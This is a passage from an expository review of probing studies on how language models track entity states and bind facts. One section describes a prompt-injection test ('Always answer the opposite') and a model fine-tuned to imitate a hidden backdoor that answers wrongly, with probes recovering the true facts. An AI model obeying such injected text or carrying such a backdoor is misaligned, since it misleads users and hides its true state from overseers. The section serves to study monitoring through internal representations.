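The scores for single entities and for whole states are closer than they look. A probe that was independently right about each of seven beakers 75.5% of the time would get all seven right about 14% of the time. T5's lead over the baselines is less impressive in Alchemy, where a network with random weights comes within 11 points of it on single beakers. Most beakers never change, and the probe reads the tokens that state their contents.

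Beakers whose contents change are a better test, because a probe that assumes no change always gets them wrong. BART's probe was right on about 55% of these beakers and about 87% of the others. When the probe was wrong about a beaker, 63% of the time it had labeled the beaker empty, so it may have relied partly on the link between the word "drain" and empty beakers. The linear probe also missed much of the state information in the encodings. It got 7.6% of whole states right, while a full BART decoder trained to write out the state from the same kind of encoding got 53.5%. The decoder got none right when the encoder had random weights.

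### Which mention, and which word

Li and colleagues trained a separate probe for each position in the opening description to find where the information was. Their table gives the percentage of beakers whose final contents the probe predicted correctly from a single token, using "the third beaker has 4 blue," as the example. Both models split "beaker" into two tokens. The last row is for the colour word of the next beaker.

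| Token | BART | T5 |
|---|---|---|
| the | 39.4 | 42.1 |
| third | 41.4 | 58.1 |
| be | 42.1 | 42.4 |
| aker | 41.5 | 40.7 |
| has | 58.5 | 64.8 |
| 4 | 68.6 | 66.7 |
| blue | 74.3 | 67.9 |
| , | 64.8 | 63.5 |
| next colour | 34.5 | 32.9 |

For BART, a probe reading only the colour word did almost as well as one reading the average over the whole description. A probe reading the next beaker's colour word did hardly better than always guessing the most common final state, which is right 32.4% of the time. So in Alchemy, a beaker's state can be read mostly from its own description, and within that description mostly from the words for its contents.

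In TextWorld, however, accuracy on entities fell by only one to three points when the probe had to read facts about one entity from mentions of another, such as using the words "old key" to tell whether the chest is open. Each mention may carry information about much of the room, or the rooms may be predictable, since guessing the most common final state is right for 81.8% of entities.

In TextWorld, probes did better when they read an entity's last mention than its first. T5's probes got the whole state right 58.6% of the time from the last mention, 51.5% from the first and 53.8% from the average of all mentions. Probes could read facts that relate two entities, such as "the key is in the chest", from either name alone. T5's probes got all such relations in a state right 55.5% of the time from one name and 54.4% from both, though BART's did better with both (49.6% against 41.4%). An object-box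 pair is a relation of this kind, so the object token and the box token are both reasonable places to read.

### A state that no text described

Li and colleagues also tested whether the decoder uses the state at these tokens. They took two texts with the same opening description. The first text then described draining the first beaker completely, and the second described draining the second beaker instead. They ran the encoder on both texts, then replaced only the first text's vectors for the opening description of the second beaker with the matching vectors from the second text. The words at these positions were identical, so any difference between the original and replacement vectors could only come from what the encoder had added from the rest of the text.

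If the vectors carry the current state, the decoder should continue as though both beakers were empty. With T5, 75.4% of the instructions it wrote were possible with both beakers empty, compared with 37.9% using the first text's own vectors and 29.1% using the second's. For BART, 57.7% were possible, compared with 20.4% and 16.1%. The effect is large, but the splice is imperfect, since about 90% of T5's instructions were possible when it worked from an ordinary encoding of either text.

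The thesis *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) tested models on Alchemy through their predictions instead of a probe, and the results were less encouraging than the probing results. It concludes that the models either do not capture the state or do not use it. The splice experiment is evidence that fine-tuned models use some of the state, but it measures an average shift in what they write and does not explain their mistakes.

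### Models that read from left to right

The Alchemy results depend on the encoders in BART and T5, which compute each token's vector from the whole input, including the words after it. The vector at "blue" in the opening description can therefore reflect an instruction, several sentences later, to drain that beaker. Most current language models compute a token's vector without using the words after it.

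In left-to-right models such as CodeLlama and Llama, the vector at "jar" in "The jar is in Box 2" is the same whether or not the next sentence removes the jar. A probe at that token can at best read the starting state and predict what usually happens next. To read a later state, the researcher has to use a token in or after the phrase that changes it. Tang and colleagues trained probes at the box number in each operation phrase and at the final token of the text.

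The information available at an entity's own mention also depends on the type of model. An encoder can revise the vectors at the first mention using later text, but a left-to-right model can only store new information at later tokens, which may already be about something else.

### Two entities on one token

Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, studied whether a single token in a left-to-right model can carry facts about more than one entity. They wrote 10,000 prompts, each describing eight characters in four sentences apiece, and every description implies one of 15 traits, such as "patient" or "brave". They read Qwen3-32B's vectors at the full stop of each sentence, in layer 45 of 64, because in early tests traits had been easier to read from full stops than from random tokens.

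An ordinary probe uses one set of weights for "patient" at every token. Their multi-slot probe has K sets, called slots, and a router for each character that decides how much weight to give each slot. For the activation h at token t and the character e, it computes

- slot weights: α = softmax(R_eᵀh)
- trait scores from slot k: z_k = W_kᵀh
- trait probabilities: p = softmax(α₁z₁ + … + α_K z_K)

Suppose Alice is patient and Bob, described next, is brave. At a full stop in Bob's description, Alice's router can favour a slot that detects "the previous character is patient", while Bob's router favours one that detects "the current character is brave". The slots and routers learned these roles during joint training to predict, at each full stop, the trait of every character described so far. Each prompt gives 4 × (1 + 2 + … + 8) = 144 labelled examples.

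Over all these examples, the probe was right 29.7% of the time with one slot, 47.0% with two, 54.2% with three and 56.3% with four. Guessing among 15 traits would give about 7%. The four-slot probe was nearly perfect for the current character and did well for the previous one. Accuracy fell sharply for earlier characters, except for the first in the list, whose trait stayed readable far into the text.

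One slot had specialised in the current character and another in the previous one. The correlation between their weights was only 0.11, so the model represents "brave" in largely different directions depending on which of the two characters is brave. A probe trained only on current characters would miss most of the information about the previous character in the same token's activations.

The multi-slot probe is not strictly linear, because the router's weights also depend on the activation and multiply the scores. The probe could therefore compute some of the information itself instead of reading it from the activation, as the non-linear probe for Othello's colours did. Bogdan and Lindsey checked this by training an independent linear probe for each combination of token and character. These probes scored 50.3% overall and showed the same pattern, with the current, preceding and first characters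 easiest to read.

### Which questions each slot serves

To find out what the model does with the slots, the researchers used short lists such as "Zed is strong. Alice is tall. Bob is cool." They made a second version of each list with a name or trait changed, then copied activations from the changed version into the original. Copying activations at the changed character's sentence alters the current-entity information. Copying them at the next character's sentence, which is identical in both versions, alters only what the model has carried forward about the previous character.

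When the question was who came after Alice, copying the next character's activations moved the model towards the second version's correct answer. The model apparently identifies Bob by locating a token that encodes "the previous character is Alice". In another test, the question was whether any neighbouring characters had opposite traits. Adding the direction for "the previous character is uncool" at the word "cool" made the model more likely to answer yes. The effect came through the MLP, which can combine the two slots.

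Questions about a single character gave the opposite result. The researchers asked the model whether anyone in the list was tall, or what the tall character was called. Replacing the activations on Alice's tokens changed the model's answer, but replacing those on Bob's tokens had almost no effect, even though a probe can read Alice's trait from Bob's tokens.

Many models struggle with sentences that put two facts on one word. Given "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks", Qwen3-32B chose the right object for a person and verb barely more often than chance. Larger open models also made many mistakes, though most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly succeeded, so the limits of the prior-entity slot in Qwen may not apply to frontier models. None of these experiments changes a trait in a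 later sentence, for example by making a tall character short.

### How a model marks what belongs together

A different approach is to read each word at its own token and then work out which words belong together. This requires a signal that links them. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found such a signal with texts that place, for example, Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They proposed that the activation at a name or country is a sum of two vectors:

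- name: Z = f(name) + b(k)
- country: Z = g(country) + c(k)

The vectors f and g encode the word itself, while b(k) and c(k) encode only that the word belongs to pair number k. To find where Bob lives, the model selects the country whose pair number matches Bob's.

If this is right, swapping the pair vectors of France and Thailand should make the model place Alice in Thailand without changing either country's name. The researchers estimated the difference between the two pair vectors by averaging over many texts, then added it to one country's activation and subtracted it from the other's. In LLaMA 30B, accuracy on questions about Alice, judged against the original text, fell from 99% to 0%, and accuracy on questions about Bob fell from 100% to 3%. Swapping the names' pair vectors instead had almost the same effect. Swapping both restored the original pairs, and accuracy returned to 97% and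 99%. Using random vectors instead of the estimated ones had almost no effect.

In longer lists, models use more than position to find the answer. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine models and found three signals that they use to retrieve a word's partner from a text such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie". The positional signal identifies the clause by its place in the list. The lexical signal identifies it by the word in the question. The reflexive signal points directly to the answer word. With 20 clauses, the positional signal determined the answer almost alone at the beginning and end of the list, but it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle, where the other two signals had more influence.

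The reflexive signal exists because the model reads tokens in order. In "Tim loves tea", the model cannot copy "tea" back to the earlier token "Tim", so it cannot answer who loves tea by looking for a name marked with "tea". A probe that relies on only one kind of binding signal could fail in a long text even when the model answers correctly.

### Building facts from single words

*Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) used binding to extract complete facts from texts that describe two people, each with a name, a country, a favourite food and an occupation. Each of these four categories has a linear probe, which is applied to every token and outputs either one of the listed values or nothing. For example, the country probe should output Peru at "Peru" and nothing at "Laura". The probes read layer 20 of Tulu-2-13B,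 a 40-layer model based on Llama 2, because the information was strongest in the middle layers. When a word had two tokens, as the foods did, the information was at the second token.

To join the words, they needed to measure how strongly two tokens are bound. They started with a text about two people and moved the pair vectors to their midpoint, so that the model could only guess which country belonged to whom. They then calculated which pairs of small changes, one to a name and one to a country, would make the right answer more likely again. The 50 strongest directions, out of 5,120, gave the similarity

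d(s, t) = Z_sᵀ U S² Uᵀ Z_t

Here Z_s and Z_t are the activations at the two tokens in layer 15, U contains the 50 directions, and S contains their strengths. The method matches each country, food and occupation to the name with the highest similarity.

This recovered exactly the right six facts for 97% of texts made of template sentences, 55% of short stories that GPT-3.5 had written from the same facts, and 26% of Spanish translations of those stories. The mistakes were usually small. On the stories, the overlap between the extracted and true facts (the number in both sets divided by the number in either) averaged 0.90. Replacing the 50 directions with random ones reduced the overlap to 0.32, so most of the success depends on finding the right binding signal.

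The method has trouble with unusual word order. When a text introduced Alice and Bob and then gave the country of "the latter" before that of "the former", the method got both countries right only 44% of the time. Binding at random would give 25%, and matching names to countries by order would give 0%. In a text with three people, the similarity score did not clearly separate the second from the third.

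Feng and colleagues did not test texts in which facts change. Tracking such changes would require more than binding, as the box task shows. "Put the jar into Box 2" and "Remove the jar from Box 2" both connect the jar with Box 2, so a method that only matched objects to boxes might report the same fact for both sentences. It would also need to identify how the phrase relates the object to the box, and whether a later phrase has ended that relation.

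### Correct facts behind wrong answers

Reading facts from the tokens that describe them is most useful when the model's answers are unreliable. Feng and colleagues compared their probes with asking the model about each person. They then put the instruction "Always answer the opposite" before the text as an example of a prompt injection, which is untrusted input designed to change a model's behaviour. The table gives the percentage of texts for which each method recovered all six facts.

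| | Asking | Probes | Asking, with injection | Probes, with injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 100 | 97 | 7 | 98 |
| Stories | 93 | 55 | 4 | 55 |
| Spanish | 40 | 26 | 6 | 24 |

The injection badly degraded the model's answers but barely affected the probes. This is perhaps the easiest case for a probe, because a model must still compute the right answer to give its opposite.

In a harder case, the researchers fine-tuned the model to answer questions about Spanish texts wrongly, to imitate a hidden backdoor. Asking the model then recovered none of the facts. The probes' facts still had an overlap of 0.68 with the true ones, down from 0.78 before the fine-tuning, but the share of texts with all six facts right fell from 26% to 9%. The backdoor thus affected both the answers and the stored facts, but the answers much more. A third test used people whose gender did not match the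 stereotype for their occupation. The probes were less biased than the model's answers but still biased, so some of the bias seems to enter when the model binds the facts together.

Models also give wrong answers without any interference. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave Pythia-1.4B lists of six names, each with a task, followed by distracting text and a question about one name. They applied a probe to the last token of the question. In the fully trained model, the probe found the right task in 225 of the 272 cases that the model answered wrongly, compared with only 75 of 330 early in training. *Legible Failures* (2026) corrected models by pushing the activation towards the probe's answer whenever that answer differed from the model's. Accuracy rose by an average of 17 percentage points across eight models, but the push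 also made between 3% and 36% of the originally right answers wrong.

A probe can be right where the model is wrong even if no information was lost before the output, as a counterexample from Ravulapalli and Chadha shows. Suppose a model choosing between answers A and B always gives A a score of 0, and gives B a score of −2 when A is right and −1 when B is right. The model will always choose A, and a probe could be correct on every one of its errors, but the right answer can still be read from B's score. They also trained one classifier on the last layer's vector and another on the model's scores for 25 possible tasks, and tested both on questions with new wording. On the fully trained model's errors, the first was right 14.0% of the time and the second 18.1%, with no detectable difference in how well their probabilities fitted the correct answers. With only 20 training examples per task,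 this comparison could easily have missed a real loss of information.

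## Training a probe for exists, removed and does not exist

The facts that Feng and colleagues recovered from single words stayed the same throughout each text. To study facts that change, Tang and colleagues trained a probe on phrases about putting objects into boxes, moving them and taking them out. They suspected that a model marks an object as removed when it processes the REMOVE phrase, and that this mark, which they called a "remove tag", later makes the object less likely to appear in the answer. They designed the three-way probe to find which tokens and layers carry the suspected tag.

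### The texts

A program generated 5,000 sequences, each of which describes the seven boxes and then lists twelve operations. Each sequence therefore has 19 phrases, one for each box and one for each operation. Every box starts with at least one object and never holds more than three, and the program chooses PUT, REMOVE or MOVE with equal probability at each step.

The rewording that places every object before its box number also changed the MOVE sentences, so "Move the apple from Box 1 into Box 2" became "Move the apple in Box 1 into Box 2". As a side effect, the first box number now follows "in Box", just as it does in the opening description, "The apple is in Box 1". The description puts the apple in Box 1 and the move takes it out, so a probe at the number can't use the preceding two words to distinguish the two cases.

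The program saves each sequence after every operation and adds a question about each of the seven boxes, which turns 5,000 sequences into 420,000 texts. Most of the text is repeated, and later words do not affect the vectors of earlier ones, so there are only about 95,000 distinct phrases in context (5,000 × 19).

Tang and colleagues used 45% of the data for training, 10% for development and 45% for testing. They trained most of their other probes on a small sample, but they trained the three-way probe on the whole training set because the labels "exists" and "removed" are rare.

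### What the labels record

The probe uses phrase-local labels. An object-box pair gets "exists" if the current phrase places the object in the box, "removed" if the phrase takes it out, and "does not exist" if the phrase does neither. The table shows these labels for some of the pairs in the earlier example, with the cumulative label at the end of the text in the last column for comparison.

| Pair | Opening description of Box 2 | PUT: watch, Box 1 | REMOVE: jar, Box 2 | MOVE: apple, Box 0 to Box 1 | Cumulative, at the end |
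|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| jar, Box 2 | exists | does not exist | removed | does not exist | removed |
| clock, Box 2 | exists | does not exist | does not exist | does not exist | exists |
| watch, Box 1 | does not exist | exists | does not exist | does not exist | exists |
| apple, Box 0 | does not exist | does not exist | does not exist | removed | removed |
| apple, Box 1 | does not exist | does not exist | does not exist | exists | exists |
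| peach, Box 1 | does not exist | does not exist | does not exist | does not exist | exists |

The clock stays in Box 2 throughout, but its label is "does not exist" in every phrase after the first. A more accurate name for this label would be "not affected by this phrase".

The paper lists the three labels without defining the last one for an object that is sitting in a box the phrase doesn't mention. The phrase-local reading follows from an experiment in its appendix. There, Tang and colleagues retrained the probe on cumulative labels to see whether the removal of an apple from Box 1 was still readable in a later phrase about a banana and Box 2. The comparison would make no sense if the original labels had already carried the apple's removal forward. In another appendix, though, they describe "does not exist" as the label for objects that have never existed in the world, which fits cumulative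 labels better. A prediction of "does not exist" from this probe is therefore no evidence that the model treats the object as absent. (The retrained probe did little better than chance, a result that bears on whether the model keeps a running record.)

### Seven hundred classifiers

There are 700 linear classifiers, one per object-box pair, for each layer and each of the two reading points (the object token and the box token). Each classifier computes softmax(Wh + b), where h is the activation vector and W has three rows, one per state. In CodeLlama-13B, h has 5,120 numbers, so one classifier has 3 × 5,120 + 3 = 15,363 parameters and each set of 700 has about 10.8 million.

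All 700 classifiers receive the same vector. At "jar" in "Remove the jar from Box 2", the classifier for the jar and Box 2 should predict "removed", and the other 699 should predict "does not exist".

Training runs for five epochs (passes through the data) in batches of 1,024. It uses Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight, with a learning rate of 0.0001 and no penalty on large weights. The paper's probes for the final contents of the boxes trained for 64 epochs at a learning rate ten times higher, but on far fewer texts.

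The main difficulty is that any one pair seldom changes. If each operation involves one object, the twelve operations in a sequence include about four of each type, and eight of them (the REMOVE and MOVE phrases) take something out of a box. The 2,250 training sequences therefore contain about 18,000 "removed" labels, or only about 26 for each of the 700 pairs. By the same count, each pair gets at least 48 "exists" labels, from PUT, MOVE and the opening descriptions. Each pair's remaining 42,700 or so labels are all "does not exist".

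A classifier could get a very low average loss from such data by always predicting "does not exist". Tang and colleagues therefore weighted each example by the inverse of its label's frequency:

loss = −w(y) × log p(y), where w(y) = 1 / (share of examples with label y).

With these weights, the 26 "removed" examples together count as much as the 42,700 "does not exist" examples, so each "removed" example counts about 1,640 times as much as each "does not exist" example.

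### Scoring when almost every label is the same

Class imbalance distorts the accuracy score as well as the training. The next table shows the accuracy a probe would get on a REMOVE phrase that affects one pair if it always predicted "does not exist".

| Pairs included in the average | Number of pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every object with every box | 700 | 99.9% |
| Every object with the current box | 100 | 99.0% |
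| The current object with every box | 7 | 85.7% |
| The current object with the current box | 1 | 0% |

Tang and colleagues use the last of these as their main score. They also plot the averages over the current box and over the current object, to check that the vectors carry information about each.

The restricted score covers only the pair named in each phrase. That pair is always labelled "exists" or "removed", so the score never tests "does not exist" and never penalises false alarms on other pairs. A probe that predicted "removed" for all 700 pairs after the word "Remove", and "exists" for all of them after "Put", would get every such phrase right. Guessing at random between the two labels would be right half the time.

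When the model processes the object token "watch" in "Put the watch into Box 1", it has not yet read the box number, and nothing earlier indicates where the watch will go. Yet Tang and colleagues report that the object-token probe is almost perfect when they exclude MOVE phrases. The probe can be this accurate across phrases that end in different boxes only if its classifiers for nearly all seven boxes predict "exists" at "watch".

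The weighted loss encourages this. Among phrases that begin "Put the watch", the correct label for the watch and Box 1 is "exists" about one time in seven and "does not exist" the other six. But each "exists" example counts several hundred times as much, so predicting "exists" gives the lower loss. The object-token score therefore shows that a probe can read which object the phrase names and whether the phrase adds or removes it, but for PUT it cannot show that the vector contains information about the box.

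Precision and recall would reveal false alarms. Recall is the share of true cases that a probe finds, and precision is the share of its positive predictions that are correct. Tang and colleagues report both for a different set of probes, which read the box number in each operation phrase and predict whether each object is now in that box. In CodeLlama-13B, these probes were 88% accurate on objects mentioned in the text. But over all objects, they found only 29% of those in the box, and only 13% of their "present" predictions were correct.

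Another remedy is to score separately the cases in which a shortcut would fail. *Whack a mole with a broken hammer* does this for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model reading the event log of a simulated login system. The system's current state is not written in the log, but a reader can work it out from the events. A linear probe predicted the state correctly 88.6% of the time. On logs where only the order of events determined the final state, it scored 80.8%, while no method that ignored order could exceed 60.4%. Despite its high overall accuracy, the probe could not distinguish two failed logins from the locked account that follows a third, at any layer.

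The MOVE operation in the box task allows a similar test. "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1" and "Move the apple in Box 1 to Box 0" contain the same objects and numbers, so which box loses the apple depends only on the order of the numbers.

### Which layers, and which token

In both CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B, accuracy on the pair named in the phrase is high in early layers, and the signal is strongest at around layers 5 to 10. The probe can read it at both the object and box tokens, but is more accurate at the box token.

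The peak comes at about the same layer number in both models, but CodeLlama-13B has 40 layers and Llama-3.1-70B has 80, so the relative depth is half as great in the larger model. This makes sense if the probe is reading the phrase itself, because attention needs only a few layers to bring "Remove" to "jar", or "Remove" and "jar" to "2", and should not need more in a deeper network. Probes for the contents of the box in the question read the last token of the text and do best near the final layers.

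Tang and colleagues made separate confusion matrices for each operation, which count how often each true label received each prediction. They used layer 8 of CodeLlama-13B and layer 10 of Llama-3.1-70B, where accuracy is close to its maximum. In both models, most of the confusion at the object token comes from MOVE phrases, while MOVE does not stand out at the box token.

In "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1", the apple and Box 0 should get "removed", and the apple and Box 1 should get "exists". The words up to "apple" don't determine either label because they don't name either box. The words up to each box number are enough to determine that box's label.

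Tang and colleagues use this to explain why the object-token probe on Llama-3.1-70B reaches a maximum of about 0.84. One operation in three is a MOVE, and if the probe can only guess between "exists" and "removed" on those, it gets half of them wrong:

1 − 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6 ≈ 0.83.

This calculation counts each operation phrase once. Counting MOVE's two pairs separately would make them half of all the pairs in the operations and lower the limit to 0.75, while including the opening descriptions would raise it. Comparing two probes on different mixtures of phrases would therefore require recalculating the limit.

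The 0.84 limit also assumes that the vector at "apple" doesn't show where the apple is. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that a probe score can only be interpreted against a floor, the score that simple inputs can already reach, and a ceiling, the best score that the full input allows. By that definition, 0.84 is not the ceiling at the object token, because the text before "Move the apple" already states or implies that the apple is in Box 0, and an object can only leave the box that contains it.

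The probes could do better if the model carried this fact forward to "apple". The classifier for Box 0 could predict "removed", because the apple is there and about to move, and the classifiers for the other six boxes could predict "exists", because the apple must go to one of them. Both predictions would be right under the restricted score. The probe reaches only about 0.84, which suggests that the apple's current box is not available at this token in a form that the classifiers can use. This evidence is weak, because there are only about 26 "removed" examples per pair and the classifiers may not have learned to use the information.

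### Later phrases in longer texts

Tang and colleagues also plot accuracy at layer 5 against a phrase's position in the text, from the first of the seven descriptions to the last of the twelve operations. Accuracy falls roughly linearly at the box token as operations accumulate, but holds steady at the object token. Llama-3.1-70B shows the same pattern.

Leaving out MOVE widens the gap between the two probes. The object-token probe becomes almost perfect, because MOVE was its main source of error, but the box-token probe becomes considerably less accurate. The box-token probe must therefore be more accurate on MOVE than on the other phrases, and the paper does not explain why.

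The researchers think the signal at the box token weakens as the context grows. They suggest this could explain why models track entities better when they write out intermediate steps, since each step then depends on a shorter stretch of text. This explanation is doubtful for removals. Erasing the remove tag at the box token did not bring the removed object back into the model's answer, so weakening the tag should not matter much either.

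The way the program saves its texts may explain part of the decline. The first operation in a sequence appears in all twelve saved versions, and the twelfth appears in only one. If training used every saved version, as the paper's count of examples implies, early operations had up to twelve times as much influence on the classifiers as late ones. The steady accuracy at the object token does not rule this out, because the task there is easier and the probe may need fewer examples. Retraining with equal weight for every position would show how much of the decline remains.

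### One probe for each pair, or one for all

Training a separate classifier for each object-box pair requires the fewest assumptions. The weights for removing a jar from Box 2 can differ completely from those for removing a hat from Box 5, and a researcher can compare them to see whether the model represents both removals the same way. However, each classifier has 15,363 parameters to fit, and only a few dozen phrases mention its pair.

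For TextWorld, Li and colleagues instead scored every proposition with the same weights, using eᵀWh + b. In the box task, e could encode "the jar is in Box 2". Every "removed" phrase would then help train the same W, giving the probe about 18,000 examples instead of 26.

A full W for vectors of 5,120 numbers has 26 million entries per label, more than twice as many as the 700 separate classifiers have in total. Writing W as the product of two narrow matrices, 5,120 × 64 and 64 × 5,120, reduces this to about 0.66 million per label. The probe can then use at most 64 directions in the activation for each label, which may be enough if the model represents all removals in a similar way.

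There is some evidence that models use a common format for related facts. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) studies how models represent which attribute belongs to which entity. It finds a small linear subspace from which a probe can predict the numerical index of a relation, with an R² of about 0.95 across different patterns of text. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always predicting the average.

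The subspace shifted slightly between contexts, and predictions improved when the researchers corrected for the shift. A shared probe trained on one kind of text may therefore have the right directions but the wrong constants for another, as happened with the Sudoku probes near the end of a puzzle.

Success with a shared probe is also more informative than success with 700 separate classifiers, because one set of weights can work only if the signals for different pairs have something in common. Separate classifiers could work even if all 700 signals were unrelated. A shared probe's failure is harder to interpret, because the model may represent the pairs in different ways or the vector e may describe them poorly.

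### What to keep out of the training data

In any design, the training and test sets should not share a sequence. Each opening description appears in 84 saved texts (12 lengths × 7 questions), with the same activation vectors every time. A random split of those texts would leave nearly every test phrase with an exact copy in the training data, and a classifier with thousands of weights could score well by memorising the copies. Tang and colleagues report the proportions of their split but not whether they divided complete sequences or individual texts.

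Li and colleagues split the TextWorld data by world, training on 4,000 games from 79 generated worlds and evaluating on 500 games from nine others. All the worlds had the same room layout but different arrangements of objects, so the probe could not rely on remembering where the key was in a particular world.

Dividing the data by sequence leaves all 100 objects in both the training and test sets. This is unavoidable with separate classifiers, because the classifier for the jar and Box 2 can't be trained without examples of the jar. A shared probe could be trained on 80 objects and tested on the other 20. If it still recognised removals, the signal would have to be at least partly independent of the object. The same probe could also be trained on the jar in Boxes 0 to 5 and tested on the jar in Box 6.

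Every REMOVE phrase in these texts begins with "Remove", so a probe trained only on these texts might respond to that word rather than to the change it describes. Testing the probe on "Take the jar out of Box 2" would help show which it responds to.

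## Checking how much the text alone gives away

A probe that detected only the word "Remove" and the two names after it would label every REMOVE phrase in the box texts correctly, but this would not be evidence that the model tracks entity states. Older checks test whether the probe has learned the task by itself, while a newer method measures how much of the probe's score the text alone accounts for.

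### Controls on the model and the probe

One control replaces the trained model with a copy that has random weights. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, tried this with LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes text one word at a time. They trained classifiers to predict each word's part of speech and its more detailed grammatical role from the networks' activations. With all the labelled data, the untrained network came within 3 percentage points of the best trained one on parts of speech and within 8 on grammatical roles. It did worse than a baseline that gives each word its most common tag when the classifiers had only 1% of the data.

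Zhang and Bowman suspected that the classifiers were memorising combinations of neighbouring words and their tags. To test this, they trained classifiers to identify a nearby word from a single activation vector. The classifiers were more accurate with activations from untrained networks than with those from any trained network. An untrained network's activations can therefore be informative about nearby words, and a phrase-local label depends only on those words.

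Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, changed the labels instead of the model. Their control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising the label for each word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The table gives their results, in per cent, for parts of speech in the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

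| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer adds 0.1 points on the real task and over 21 on the arbitrary one, so the probe uses the extra capacity almost entirely to memorise. Using fewer training examples or penalising large weights could also raise selectivity. Dropout, which switches off random inputs during training, was then the most popular way to constrain a probe, but it did not reliably raise selectivity. Even the linear probe learned most of the arbitrary labels, so a linear probe with thousands of weights, like each classifier in the three-way probe, can still memorise.

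*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that such a control task is too unlike language. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's label.

More recent studies design the control around a specific shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a probe predicts which of a model's internal states will lead to success. It could do well using only a state's position and how often that position succeeds. The control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed this control.

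*Refit the Probe* (2026) applies a similar control to state tracking. One of its tasks is parity, where the state is whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. When the control swapped whole label histories between sequences, the probe's accuracy stayed at 50%, compared with over 99.9% on the real labels.

A gap that large between accuracy on real and control labels rules out memorisation, but the text may still give the answer away. Barez and colleagues take high selectivity to mean that the activations encode the property. In the box task, this could be true even if the model did no tracking. If a researcher shuffled the labels between sequences, the control probe would fail, while a probe that recognised "Remove", "jar" and "2" would succeed on the real labels, so selectivity would be high.

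### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg's method begins with a decision about which simple inputs, O, count as giving the answer away. For a numerical target T and the full input I, the definitions are

- floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)
- ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)
- headroom = ceiling − floor
- normalized score = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Var(T | O) is the variation that remains in T once O is known, and E averages it over all inputs. The floor is the best R² possible from O alone. For labels such as "exists" and "removed", accuracy replaces R². A normalized score of 1 means the probe recovers everything the full input allows, 0 means it does no better than the best prediction from the simple inputs, and a negative score means it does worse. Garg estimates the floor by training several kinds of classifier on O, including linear models, decision trees and a small neural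 network, and keeping the one that does best on separate data.

Li and colleagues' beaker results show how much the normalized score depends on the choice of O. Their T5 probe was correct for 75.5% of beakers, and the ceiling is 100% because the text determines every beaker's contents. Guessing the most common final state is right 32.4% of the time, which gives a normalized score of (75.5 − 32.4) / (100 − 32.4), or 0.64. Assuming that nothing changed is right 62.7% of the time, and using that as the floor lowers the score to 0.34. A classifier trained on the text might raise the floor further. Garg recommends choosing O before looking at any probe scores, and reporting a series of increasingly informative floors when no single choice is obvious.

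Headroom can disappear because the label depends on almost nothing outside O, which raises the floor to the ceiling, or because the rest of the input reveals too little about the label, which lowers the ceiling towards the floor. The ceiling fell in this way when Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of simulated scientific studies and then tested them on noisier ones. The R² of a probe for the total information provided by the studies dropped from 0.64 to 0.40, which alone would suggest that the model had got worse. But the ceiling had also dropped, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the normalized score rose from 0.78 to 0.82.

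The text determines every label no matter how long it gets, so the maximum accuracy possible from the text does not fall in later phrases. The three-way probe's drop in accuracy at the box token in those phrases must have another cause.

### Othello without the flips

Garg ran 1,000 random games through the original Othello-GPT and trained new probes on its activations. The three floors each use a set of facts about the moves. Each set includes the one before, and none involves working out which discs had flipped. The table shows each floor's accuracy, followed by the linear probe's normalized score against it.

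| What the floor classifier knows | Floor: black, white, empty | Linear probe's score | Floor: mine, yours, empty | Linear probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move number and the square's location | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Also whether the square was among the last four moves, who played it, and its distance from the latest move | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Also whether, when and by whom the square was ever played | 0.80 | −0.30 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

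The last floor predicts the board as if discs never changed colour. It gets only 64% of occupied squares right, but its overall accuracy is about 0.80 because it also gets the empty squares right. The ceiling is exactly 1 because the moves determine the board.

The linear probe for colour does worse than a classifier that is given who placed each disc but no information about flips. Its accuracy of 0.74 is well above the 0.46 that Garg gives for chance but below the classifier's 0.80, so its normalized score is (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.30. The linear probe for ownership has an accuracy of 0.99 and a normalized score of 0.92 in the table. The same calculation with two-decimal figures gives (0.99 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81) = 0.95 because of rounding. The probe's accuracy to three decimals is 0.986, and with a headroom of only about 0.19, the difference of 0.004 changes the score by about 0.02.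 Rounding in the floor accounts for the rest.

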